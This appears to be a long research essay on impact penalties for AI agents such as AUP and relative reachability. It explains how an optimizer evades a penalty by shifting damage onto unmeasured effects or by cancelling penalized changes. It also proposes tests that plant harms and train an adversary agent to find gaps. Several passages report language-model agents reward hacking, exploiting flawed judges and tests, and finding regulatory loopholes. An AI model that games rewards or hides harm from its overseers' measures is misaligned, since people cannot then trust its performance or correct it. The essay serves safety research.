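Doing nothing can also be the wrong baseline from the start. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that an agent receives no penalty for side effects that would also have happened under the no-op. If the agent is driving a moving car, the no-op leads to a crash, so crashing goes unpenalized and steering safely counts as an impact. Following the road would be a better default there, but such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

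### Harm to other people's options

An immediate effect right beside the agent can also go almost unpenalized. Suppose a warehouse robot leaves a pallet in the doorway of a workshop five steps away. The robot can push the pallet aside in one step, but a worker can't move it. At $\gamma = 0.97$, the robot's Q-value for being in the workshop is about 27.8 if it first does nothing and 26.9 if it first leaves the pallet there, a difference of less than 1. For a worker at the same distance, the value of the same reward falls from 27.8 to 0.

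Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often helping one person harms another in this way. They generated gridworlds in which two people share a space and boxes can block their paths, and trained an assistant to increase one person's *empowerment*, roughly how far that person's own actions determine what happens next. The other person, a bystander, ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the levels, depending on the conditions. These figures don't measure how AUP would perform, because they count any decrease, however small, and the assistants had no impact penalty, but they suggest that the situation is common. An everyday example is a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can't meet.

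Filan asked Turner why an impact measure should track the robot's abilities when, if a robot breaks your vase, the loss seems to be yours and not the robot's. Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the answer. Designers know which actions a robot can take, but a person's possible actions are hard to list or quantify.

Turner also argued that if people can correct the robot and it can still do the right thing, they can get the right thing done through it, so the robot's remaining abilities limit how much people can lose. He added that this assumes the robot's Q-value measures the person's value, which isn't always true, since a robot might be able to get through more coffee per minute than a person can. He agreed with Filan that AUP is more useful the more correctable the agent is.

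The reply works for the pallet if the worker can tell the robot to move it. It works less well for a bystander whose instructions the robot doesn't follow, or for an injury that the robot can't heal and that doesn't limit what the robot can do. It also fails when people want to do something themselves. For example, if a pianist loses the use of their hands, a robot that can play the piano doesn't replace what they lost.

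AUP penalizes an agent for gaining options, which gives other people some protection. If a robot takes the only key to a room it couldn't enter before, its options increase and AUP penalizes the gain. If the robot can already open the door without a key and throws the key away, its options stay the same. AUP is therefore better at discouraging an agent from taking other people's resources than from destroying resources the agent has no use for.

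### Adding other people's values to the objective

Applying the same penalty to people's attainable utilities would create a new problem. Because it counts gains as well as losses, it would discourage the agent from helping anyone. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward the agent for leaving others well off. In their simplest version, the agent does its task first and other agents act afterward. When the agent's last action brings the world to a final state $s'$, its reward is

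$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, and each $V$ is a possible value function for whoever comes next, giving the total reward they can expect from state $s'$. $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is correct. The *caring coefficients* $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's. Before the final step, the agent receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$.

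The experiments used a gridworld modeled on Minecraft, where two agents each need wood, a hammer and the only key to make a box in a factory. In the first experiment, the second agent arrived after the first had left. When the weight $\alpha_2$ was 0, the first agent kept the key when it left. With a small positive weight it returned the key, and with larger weights it also carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent.

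In another experiment, both agents act at the same time, and the first receives a share of the second's reward at every step. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the results were:

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
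| Above 1 | Waits while the second agent uses the key | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough for the first agent to return it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues didn't run AUP on this task, but its formula suggests that it would penalize returning the key. AUP compares each action with doing nothing, which leaves the key in the agent's hand, so handing it back is the action that would change the agent's own auxiliary values.

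How well the remedy works depends heavily on the weight given to each agent. In another of their examples, three agents want to reach an exit, and the second loses 20 points whenever someone walks through its garden. If the first agent gives the second no weight, it takes the shortcut through the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer route. A person whom the designers give no weight or forget to include is as unprotected as under the original task reward.

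The formula for counting the other agents' values also affects what the first agent does. In a level where several agents want to play with a doll, averaging their values leads the first agent to leave the doll close to most of them. If the formula considers only the worst-off agent, the first agent minimizes the longest walk any of them has to make. A third version penalizes losses relative to the starting state but gives no credit for improvements. With this version, the first agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would hurt one of the others.

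The method also assumes knowledge that AUP was designed to do without. The agent needs a probability distribution over other people's value functions, or over their reward functions when everyone acts at once. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest getting this distribution from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but don't attempt to build a realistic one. They also assume that the other agents follow fixed policies, and acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on scales that are hard to compare. In the sequential version, the agent may have a reason never to finish, because it isn't penalized for harming others until it finishes. They prove that this can't happen when there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish.

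Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, changing which outcomes count as harming that person doesn't change what it learns. In Balogh's system, the designers grade outcomes by their effect on the recipient, and the agent may not take an action with a low grade when a better one is available. The grades also account for delayed harm. For example, if someone has asked for water, the only water at hand is poisoned and two steps remain, putting off the request does no immediate harm but gets a low grade because it leaves too little time to fetch clean water. Networks trained this way caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. The tests used small worlds in which the designers had defined every harm in advance, and the guarantees don't extend beyond worlds specified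 this way.

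## How an optimizer uses effects that carry no penalty

Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which introduced AUP, opens with a requirement from Yudkowsky's *Safe impact measure* (2015). The measure must be so broad that no clever agent could find "some special type of variance that evades the measure". A few random auxiliary rewards fall well short of this, because distant, delayed or visually small harms can leave all of them unchanged.

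Yudkowsky's page also requires that the measure not raise so many false alarms that every strategy looks high-impact. Counting every affected particle would fail this test because even a sneeze has a slight gravitational effect on distant galaxies. Yudkowsky hopes that some simple quantity, roughly "impact on everything", could set an upper limit on the impact on everything people care about. AUP's original auxiliary set, which contained every computable utility function, was an attempt at such a quantity. A random sample can't set an upper limit, because its average can be zero while the harm is large. The post *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* similarly argues that, to make up for a flawed training objective, an impact measure would have to "capture basically everything you might care about".

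An agent trained with a coverage gap can behave in three ways. In *neglect*, it causes a harm it would have caused anyway, because the penalty doesn't cover that harm. For example, the robot crushes a jig that no auxiliary reward depends on. This result is no worse than training without AUP. In *substitution*, the agent causes less of a penalized harm and more of an unpenalized one. In *compensation*, it pairs a penalized change with an opposite change, so the auxiliary values end up where they would have been. Substitution and compensation can both leave the designers worse off than if they had used no penalty.

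### Moving damage to where it costs nothing

An invented example shows how substitution works. A robot installs shelves and works faster if it is rough with the room. Let $x$ be the damage it does to the floor, which the auxiliary set registers, and $y$ the damage it does to the wiring, which the set doesn't register. The robot gains $2\sqrt{x+y}$ on its task, and the rough work costs it $x+y$ in effort. Without a penalty, it maximizes

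$$2\sqrt{x+y}-(x+y),$$

which is greatest when the total damage is 1. The gain is then 2, the effort 1 and the net value 1. Every split between floor and wiring is equally good, so suppose the robot happens to damage both equally. Now subtract a penalty of $\lambda x$:

| | Floor damage | Wiring damage | Net task value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| Any $\lambda$ above 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

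The robot performs its task as well as before. The floor damage, which the penalty registers, disappears, but the wiring damage, which it doesn't register, doubles. Anyone who looked only at the task reward and the penalty would conclude that AUP had worked perfectly. If the designers mind a unit of wiring damage three times as much as a unit of floor damage, the total harm has risen from 2 to 3.

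In this example the robot can switch from one kind of damage to the other for free. Suppose instead that damaging the wiring takes 1.5 units of effort for each unit of damage. An unpenalized robot then damages only the floor, and a small penalty makes it more careful:

| Penalty weight | Floor damage | Wiring damage | Net task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.96 |
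| Just below 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Up to a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty works as intended. Above that, the robot moves all the damage to the wiring, and raising $\lambda$ further does not reduce that damage. A designer who tunes $\lambda$ until the registered damage reaches zero would pick a weight from the bottom row.

A larger $\lambda$ does help if wiring damage registers weakly. Suppose both kinds of damage again take equal effort, but wiring damage registers at a quarter of the strength of floor damage. At $\lambda = 1$, the robot spares the floor and does 0.64 units of damage to the wiring, up from 0.5. Wiring damage falls below 0.5 only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.66.

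In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley penalized changed cells, which slightly reduced damage to green cells but greatly increased damage to yellow ones. This is only a partial example of an optimizer switching to unpenalized effects, because the penalty itself gave the agent a reason to destroy new yellow cells.

### A general result about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that something similar happens whenever the things people value compete for the same resources. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the rest are *unmentioned*. A cost function $C$ represents the limit on shared resources. It increases with each attribute and must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

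Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender. True utility is the sum of four attributes the designers value: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The proxy is then highest when revenue and engagement are 7.07 each and the other two are zero, which lowers true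 utility to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plots, optimization ends up lowering true utility whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

A second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

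AUP doesn't fit this model exactly, because the model's proxy rewards increases in every attribute it includes, while AUP penalizes both increases and decreases. But the argument behind the first theorem still applies. Suppose an AUP penalty keeps nine attributes fixed, and a tenth affects none of the auxiliary rewards. If the tenth shares resources with the task, the agent can lower it and use the freed resources for the task without incurring a penalty. Protecting the other nine may make this worse, because the agent can then take resources only from the tenth.

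Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a positive result about limiting impact. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, and the designers build the proxy by fixing those attributes in the true utility function, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The guarantee fails if the auxiliary set leaves even one of these attributes unprotected, because that attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that limiting impact on a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

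### Where the result doesn't apply

The theorem assumes that every attribute uses up shared resources, which guarantees a trade-off. In practice, many harms don't help with any task. A robot carrying a tray gains nothing by breaking a window in the next room, so it has no reason to break it, whether or not the penalty covers the window. Other valuable things increase or decrease together. For example, a robot that needs electricity will keep the power on for everyone else in the building too. The theorem is therefore most relevant to coverage gaps in things the task could use up, such as time, space, materials or other people's safety margins.

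The loss can also be mild. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, $x$ and $y$, which can't fall below zero and must satisfy $2^x+2^y \le 20$. True utility is $x+y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Maximizing the proxy leads to $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. If both features start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, even though $y$ falls to 0.

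Neth also objects that the second theorem's condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, even though optimizing a proxy can go wrong when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Under the same trade-offs, optimizing the proxy far enough then makes things worse than leaving them alone. It is useful to ask whether a feature in a coverage gap meets this condition. An unscratched floor probably would not, but the safety of the people in the building would.

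Neth points out that using several proxies at once doesn't remove the problem, because they can all omit a feature that nobody can measure. An auxiliary set of thirty rewards has the same weakness if they all come from one encoder.

These theorems describe the result of running optimization to completion, but not how quickly it gets there. After a few million training steps, a SafeLife agent is far from completion and still breaks things by mistake.

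### Cancelling a penalized change

A hypothetical SafeLife level can illustrate compensation. Its auxiliary reward is the total brightness of the screen, which is roughly what the random-projection variant measured. Green and gray cells are equally bright. The task is to create four gray cells, and a block of four green cells is in the way. In the first version of the example, the penalty compares the final screen with the screen that doing nothing would have produced.

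| Plan | Green cells lost | Gray cells created | Change in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go around the block | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Go through the block | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Only the careful plan receives a penalty. In the destructive plan, the loss of the green cells cancels the brightness that the task adds, so the agent has an extra reason to destroy them.

AUP's usual penalty rules out this form of the trick because it compares each step with doing nothing and adds up the absolute differences. These are never negative, so later actions can't reduce a penalty the agent has already received. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves this for its own version of the penalty.

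But the step-by-step penalty has a related weakness. The Q-value after destroying the block assumes that the agent will then do whatever makes the screen brightest. Suppose the screen has no room for more lit cells, one action destroys the whole block, and the agent can afterward add one gray cell per step. If nothing could fill the gap, the loss of four cells would lower the Q-value by $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 129 at $\gamma = 0.97$. With gray cells available, the screen is short by four cells, then three, two and one, so the Q-value falls by only

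$$4\gamma+3\gamma^2+2\gamma^3+\gamma^4 \approx 9.4.$$

The penalty is 93% smaller because the agent *could* compensate. If it did create the four gray cells, the penalties for creating them would add another 9.4. The agent therefore does best to destroy the block, accept the small penalty and leave the gap empty. Similarly, the open door in Krakovna and colleagues' example goes unpenalized because the agent could close it, even though it has no reason to.

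Compensation can still avoid the penalty completely if it happens within a single action. A robot might have one action, "replace this panel", that both removes the old panel and fits a new one. AUP would then compare only the final result with the result of doing nothing. A reward that depends on brightness would not change, even if the old panel was a painting and the new one is a white board.

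The 2018 post lists stranger possibilities, such as an agent building a device that shows it the observations each auxiliary goal calls for. The device would keep the auxiliary values constant while the agent pursued its task freely. As a defense, the post proposes *intent verification*, which heavily penalizes any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects on its own task. This would penalize an agent for adding gray cells only to restore brightness, but not for following the destructive plan in the table, where clearing a path and creating gray cells both help with the task.

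### One large effect in many small steps

In the simplest case, an agent can't reduce its total penalty by spreading a large effect over many actions. Lowering a Q-value by 10 in one step adds the same penalty as lowering it by 1 in each of ten steps, and any backtracking adds more.

Discounting weakens this protection, because the penalties are part of the reward that the agent maximizes, so later ones count for less. At $\gamma = 0.97$, a loss of 10 spread evenly over 100 steps counts as only 3.2. The agent therefore benefits from doing damage slowly if it can collect the task reward before the damage is complete. A tolerance that ignored all changes below some threshold, to spare ordinary movement, would be worse, because the agent could do unlimited damage in steps just below the threshold.

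AUP also calculates each action's penalty from the current state, without counting earlier losses. In the toy world with thirty equally reachable outcomes and a very large auxiliary set, an agent with $\lambda = 0.67$ accepts a two-step detour if the short route would destroy nine or more outcomes. Suppose the agent faces a long series of tasks, each with a reward of 1 and a shortcut that saves two steps but destroys one outcome. With $m$ outcomes left, the scaled penalty for destroying one more is $0.67/m^2$. This exceeds the reward lost by taking the detour, about 0.008, only when $m$ has fallen to nine. By then the agent will have destroyed 21 of the thirty outcomes, although it would destroy at most eight for a single shortcut.

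The agent saves two steps each time, so it isn't cheating the formula. But designers who test it on one task at a time would see only small losses.

### What longer training showed in SafeLife

If a policy learns to exploit coverage gaps, more training should give it more opportunity to do so. One NeurIPS reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper asked whether the agent could "overfit" its single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects if training continued past 5 million steps.

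In response, the team extended three runs per task to 15 million steps and reported how the side-effect score changed:

| Task | Change in side-effect score |
|---|---|
| append-still-easy | −24% |
| append-still | −53% |
| prune-still-easy | −12% |
| append-spawn | +17% |

They concluded that AUP does not overfit. The three decreases count against the idea that more optimization always breaks more green patterns. The increase was modest. If AUP's side effects started at the published figure of 39% of the unpenalized agent's, they rose to about 46%.

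Still, this is weak evidence that the agents weren't exploiting gaps. The team didn't report how much the three runs varied, or any results for an unpenalized agent with the same extra training. The decreases of 24% and 12% could come from greater skill alone, since Burden and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained an unpenalized agent for longer. The 53% decrease is harder to explain that way, but on that task AUP had been slow and had earned less reward than the unpenalized agent, so it had more left to learn.

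The score counts only green cells, so it would reveal damage the agent shifted onto them but not damage it shifted onto crates, spawners or yellow cells. The score rose only on append-spawn, which is also the only task with spawners, but with three runs that could easily be chance.

The frozen Q-function is another possible cause, because ten million extra steps give the policy more time to reach situations where the Q-function's estimates are wrong. If the estimates for an action and for doing nothing are off by the same amount in the same direction, the errors cancel. But if the network mistakenly gives both the same value, the action goes unpenalized even though correct values for the auxiliary reward would have produced a penalty. With longer training, the policy could exploit such errors even if the auxiliary rewards were well chosen.

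### Why a heavier penalty doesn't close the gap

Turner and colleagues tried final penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on append-still-easy, and the agent stopped moving at weights above 0.5. Even at weights low enough for the agent to keep moving, a heavier penalty doesn't discourage effects it doesn't measure. If the agent can do the same job in a way the penalty doesn't measure, a higher weight makes that alternative more attractive, as with the wiring.

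In the submitted version of the paper, a higher weight sometimes went with a higher side-effect score, which surprised a reviewer. Substitution could produce this pattern if the damage moved onto green cells. Chance could also produce it, because those scores came only from the last episode of each run. The published version averages over the last 100 episodes.

### Whether trained policies look for loopholes

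The agent in the examples so far is assumed to find the best available plan, but a trained policy may not. Turner later argued that reward is not what a policy optimizes. In his view, during training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and the finished policy may never represent the reward at all. Training can't strengthen the use of a loophole that the policy never tries, however much reward it would bring.

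This objection affects the three behaviors differently. Neglect requires no search, since the agent only has to keep doing what it already did. Substitution requires the agent to cause the unregistered harm at least occasionally, so that training can favor that harm over the registered one, and the shelf-building robot does this from the beginning. Compensation requires two matching changes, which an agent is unlikely to make by accident unless the task already supplies one of them.

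In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using a second language model to judge its answers. Many judges wrongly accepted worthless answers, such as the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. For each type of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the small model already produced it by how often the judge accepted it. They call the result *exposure*, the expected number of times per training step that the small model is rewarded for that type of answer.

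The policy rarely gave such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the original model belonged to any of the fourteen types, and no loophole spread within 300 steps in three control runs. The researchers then added small amounts of the worthless answers to the model's earlier training. The policy went on to exploit loopholes in 12 of the main runs, and the type with the highest exposure spread first each time. The type the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of those runs. In the main runs, no type spread if it started below about 1.9 rewarded responses out of 256.

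These results support Turner's argument, because a flaw in the judge did no harm until the policy produced the matching answer often enough. But only about 0.75% of responses was enough. When Lyu and colleagues patched one flaw in each of four runs, the policy exploited a different flaw in all four. This resembles substitution, although the experiment did not involve impact measures.

In SafeLife, an untrained agent moves and changes cells at random, so it breaks green patterns far more often than the required 0.75% of the time. The same reasoning suggests that training will readily favor damage that is common, useful and carries no penalty, but will probably miss a trick that needs six particular actions in a row. Because $\lambda$ rises gradually, the penalty may also work mainly by selecting among the agent's existing habits.

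Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found failures that involved even less searching. They adapted an older set of safety gridworlds so that language models could play them as text. Each gridworld has a visible reward that leaves out safety and a hidden score that includes it. In Sokoban, where a crate can get stuck for good, all four large models they tested earned 6 to 10 points more on the visible reward than on the hidden score. In a boat race, one model stepped back and forth onto a single reward tile and continued after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating.

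Further training on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to early competence, meaning that the models already knew a strategy that got high reward, settled on it and never discovered the safer one. The pattern appeared in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and encouraging exploration didn't fix it. Neglect alone can therefore lead a policy to cause harm that its reward leaves out, even if the policy never looks for a loophole. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports a similar divergence on two reasoning tasks, where training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated.

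The objection is weaker for more capable models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites two findings from 2025. The evaluation organization METR caught OpenAI's o3 model exploiting flaws in its tests, and researchers found that training a model on harmless exploits led it to use new ones. A model that generalizes in this way doesn't need to discover each loophole separately by chance. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) built simulated environments from real regulations, leaving out the fixes lawmakers had later made to close loopholes. Models trained by reinforcement learning found strategies that obeyed the rules but defeated their purpose, without being asked to look for loopholes.

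None of these studies used AUP, so they don't show how often substitution or compensation would occur under an impact penalty. They do suggest that the frequency depends on the initial policy. A SafeLife agent begins with random actions and learns everything by trial and error, whereas a language model has already learned many human strategies, which could include ways of doing damage that a small auxiliary set doesn't detect.

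## Testing an auxiliary set and widening it

A designer can look for coverage gaps before training any agent on the task, because the gaps lie in the auxiliary set and its Q-functions. Whether an agent exploits a gap depends on its training.

The five gridworld levels were an early version of such a test, since each contained one temptation. Turner's dissertation reports results for four variants of AUP. Three of them got the best outcome on four levels and failed one, so a designer who tried two or three levels could easily have missed the flaw. But these experiments compared penalty formulas, not auxiliary sets.

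The proposed procedure below applies the same idea to the auxiliary set. Its figures are calculations, except those with a cited source.

### Listing harms and planting them

A list of side effects can be used to test AUP, even though AUP's appeal is that nobody has to write one for training. The test list only has to be a fair sample of side effects, not complete as a training list would have to be. Somebody who did not choose the features should write it.

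To avoid listing only the obvious accidents, the writer can combine the things people care about with the ways in which damage can escape the penalty. For the factory robot, the things might be the jig, the wiring, the paint store, a worker and the workshop next door. The damage to each could be:

- small in the picture;
- far from the robot;
- delayed;
- spread over many small steps;
- unlikely to result from random actions;
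- easy for the robot to undo but not for people;
- irrelevant to anything the robot could do later;
- offset by another change.

Combining five things that can be harmed with eight ways of harming them gives forty kinds of harm. The designer sets ten kinds aside for later and makes ten versions of each of the other thirty, in different places and levels, for a total of 300 versions.

The designer next simulates each harm. They save a state in which the harm is one action away and make two copies. In one copy the robot takes the harmful action, and in the other it does nothing. The penalty is the difference between the auxiliary Q-values in the two copies. For a harm that takes several actions, the designer runs the whole sequence and adds up the penalties, discounting later ones as the agent would.

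The designer also needs the penalty for a safe way of doing the same job, and the primary reward that the safe way costs. Let $P_{\text{harm}}$ and $P_{\text{safe}}$ be the two penalties before multiplication by $\lambda$, and let $c$ be the cost. The agent has a reason to choose the safe way if

$$\lambda\,(P_{\text{harm}}-P_{\text{safe}}) > c.$$

The invented robot that can either crush a jig or step around it gives these results at $\lambda = 0.5$:

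| Auxiliary set | $P_{\text{harm}}-P_{\text{safe}}$ | Largest detour cost the penalty outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| Charger, window and workbench | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| The same three and 27 unrelated rewards | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Charger and window only | −0.04 | None |

The middle row assumes that the 27 unrelated rewards change equally for both moves. Crushing the jig still changes at least one Q-value, but the agent crushes it anyway if the detour would reduce its reward by more than 0.11. A test that only checked whether any Q-value had changed would have passed this set.

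Such a test would be even more misleading with a neural network, because a network gives slightly different outputs for almost any two inputs, so nearly every harm would seem to be detected. The designer should also measure the penalties for a few hundred harmless actions, such as walking or picking up a tool, and count a harm as missed if its penalty falls within their usual range. The designer should set that range before looking at the harms.

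When the set misses a harm, the two copies can show where the signal disappeared:

| What the two copies show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The encoder's output is the same, now and in everything the robot could observe later | New features |
| The outputs differ, but the robot could collect just as much auxiliary reward in both copies | Different rewards, a longer horizon, or other people's values in the objective |
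| The robot could collect less after the harm, but the Q-function gives both copies the same value | A better-trained Q-function |
| The Q-values differ, but by too little to outweigh the cost of the safe way | A larger $\lambda$ or fewer irrelevant rewards |

The designer can check the second and third rows by having an agent pursue the auxiliary reward, starting from each copy, and comparing how much it collects.

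Somebody could run this test on SafeLife now, because Turner and colleagues released their code. They would delete a green block, a crate or a spawner from saved levels and record the change in the auxiliary Q-value. This would show whether the penalty responds to any of these objects, including the ones that the green-cell score doesn't count.

### Training an agent to cause harm cheaply

Designers plant only the forms of harm they imagine, and an optimizer may find others with smaller penalties. In the earlier brightness example, the penalty for destroying a green block was 93% smaller when the agent could have filled the gap with gray cells. A designer who planted the harm in a level without gray cells would see only the larger penalty.

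The next step is therefore to train an adversary, an agent whose job is to cause the ten withheld kinds of harm while incurring as little penalty as possible. If $H(s,a)$ is the amount of withheld harm that an action causes, the adversary's reward is

$$H(s,a)-\mu\,P(s,a),$$

where $P$ is the penalty and $\mu$ sets how much it counts. The simulator can compute $H$ because the designer knows which harms to look for. Training with several values of $\mu$ shows how much harm an agent can cause for a given penalty. A useful comparison is the penalty that a careful agent accumulates while doing the real task. If the adversary can injure a worker for less than that, the set has a serious gap.

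The designer should first train the adversary with $\mu = 0$, which removes the penalty. If it doesn't cause the harm then, its failure to cause the harm with the penalty on doesn't show that the penalty prevented it. Starting the adversary from demonstrations of the harm also helps, because one that begins with random actions could miss a gap that a more capable agent would find.

The next step is to train an ordinary AUP agent on the real task, in levels where the withheld harms are convenient shortcuts, and test it in levels it has not seen. This test needs two controls: an unpenalized agent with the same amount of training, and an agent whose auxiliary reward is the primary reward. In SafeLife, the second control did as much damage as an unpenalized agent. If it does little damage in the new test, something other than the choice of auxiliary rewards is limiting the damage.

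Once the designer repairs a gap, the harm that revealed it is no longer a fair test of the repaired set, so the next round of testing needs new withheld harms.

### What 300 passes prove

Suppose the set misses none of the 300 planted harms. If its true miss rate were $p$ and the harms were independent, it would catch all 300 with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p = 0.0099$. At 95% confidence, the miss rate is therefore at most about 1%.

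Medical researchers do the same calculation when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the 95% upper limit for $n$ patients as $3/n$, known as the rule of three. For other confidence levels, the limit is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends being flexible about the confidence level in small early trials. With 300 passes and 99% confidence, the limit is 1.5%. At 95% confidence, a single miss raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and two misses raise it to 2.1%. Lowering the 95% limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes with no misses.

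These limits apply only to the kinds of harm on the list. Testing the set on 300 broken jigs, for example, does not measure whether it catches injuries to workers. The 300 harms also may not be independent. If all ten versions of each kind always pass or fail together, the test contains only thirty independent results, and the limit is 9.5%.

The medical guide also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. Both questions apply to tests in simulation too. Damage to the wiring won't show up if the simulator doesn't represent the wiring, and a simulation that stops after fifty steps will miss a harm that appears after two hundred.

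Even a low miss rate can understate the risk, because it is an average and an optimizer does not choose its actions at random. If a factory offers a thousand ways to cut corners and the auxiliary set misses 1% of them, training will tend to favor the ten or so that carry no effective penalty.

The last step is to repeat everything with new reward weights, a retrained encoder and new levels, because one auxiliary set may pass through luck. If the designer wants to recommend a way of drawing sets, the spread of results across draws matters as much as the average. If the designer only wants one good set and keeps the best scorer of several, its score will overstate how many harms it catches. Suppose twenty independently drawn sets each miss 3% of harms, and each is tested on 100 planted harms. Any one set has only a 5% chance of catching all 100, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of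 the twenty does. The chosen set therefore needs another test, with harms that weren't used to choose it.

### Goals that cover every state

A designer can fix each gap the tests reveal by adding a reward for whatever the set missed, but that protects only things somebody thought to test. The most direct way to widen the set more generally is to make every state of the world a goal. Relative reachability, the earlier impact measure that does this, checks how easily the agent can get to each state. If a state is $n$ steps away from the agent, and would be $n'$ steps away had the agent done nothing, the loss for that state is

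$$\max(0,\ \gamma^{n'}-\gamma^{n}).$$

At $\gamma = 0.97$, moving a state from ten steps away to twelve costs 0.04, and making it unreachable costs 0.74.

Krakovna and colleagues reached nearly the same measure from a different starting point. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterward in the same environment. Their agent therefore gets an extra reward for remaining able to do an unknown future task. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely:

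$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right].$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to goal $i$, and $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that.

This version has a flaw that Krakovna and colleagues call an *interference incentive*. If a person is about to eat some food, any future task involving the food will soon be impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. The agent gets credit for a goal only to the extent that the imaginary agent could have reached it too. In worlds without randomness, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, and they prove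 that it removes the incentive to interfere.

The tests use small gridworlds. In Sushi, a dish travels along a conveyor belt toward a diner, and the agent should leave it alone. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the side or irretrievably into a corner. In the two Soko-coin levels, the agent collects coins among two or three boxes that can get stuck. The table shows the average number per episode of interferences in Sushi and of side effects in the other levels.

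| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no comparison with inaction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with the comparison | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

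Rewarding an agent for being able to return to the start amounts to giving it a single future task. This fails in Box and the coin levels because the agent's current task makes the starting state unreachable, and after that the agent can't lose any more of this reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would lose the same amount for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

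With a reward for every state, the agent avoided all the side effects on the levels small enough for an exact calculation. At each step it evaluated a new sample of ten goals instead of all of them, so no state stayed outside the set for long. AUP could do the same if it had a way to get Q-values for new rewards with little computation. Resampling would prevent the permanent gaps in coverage that one unlucky sample leaves, but it would not increase a small average penalty.

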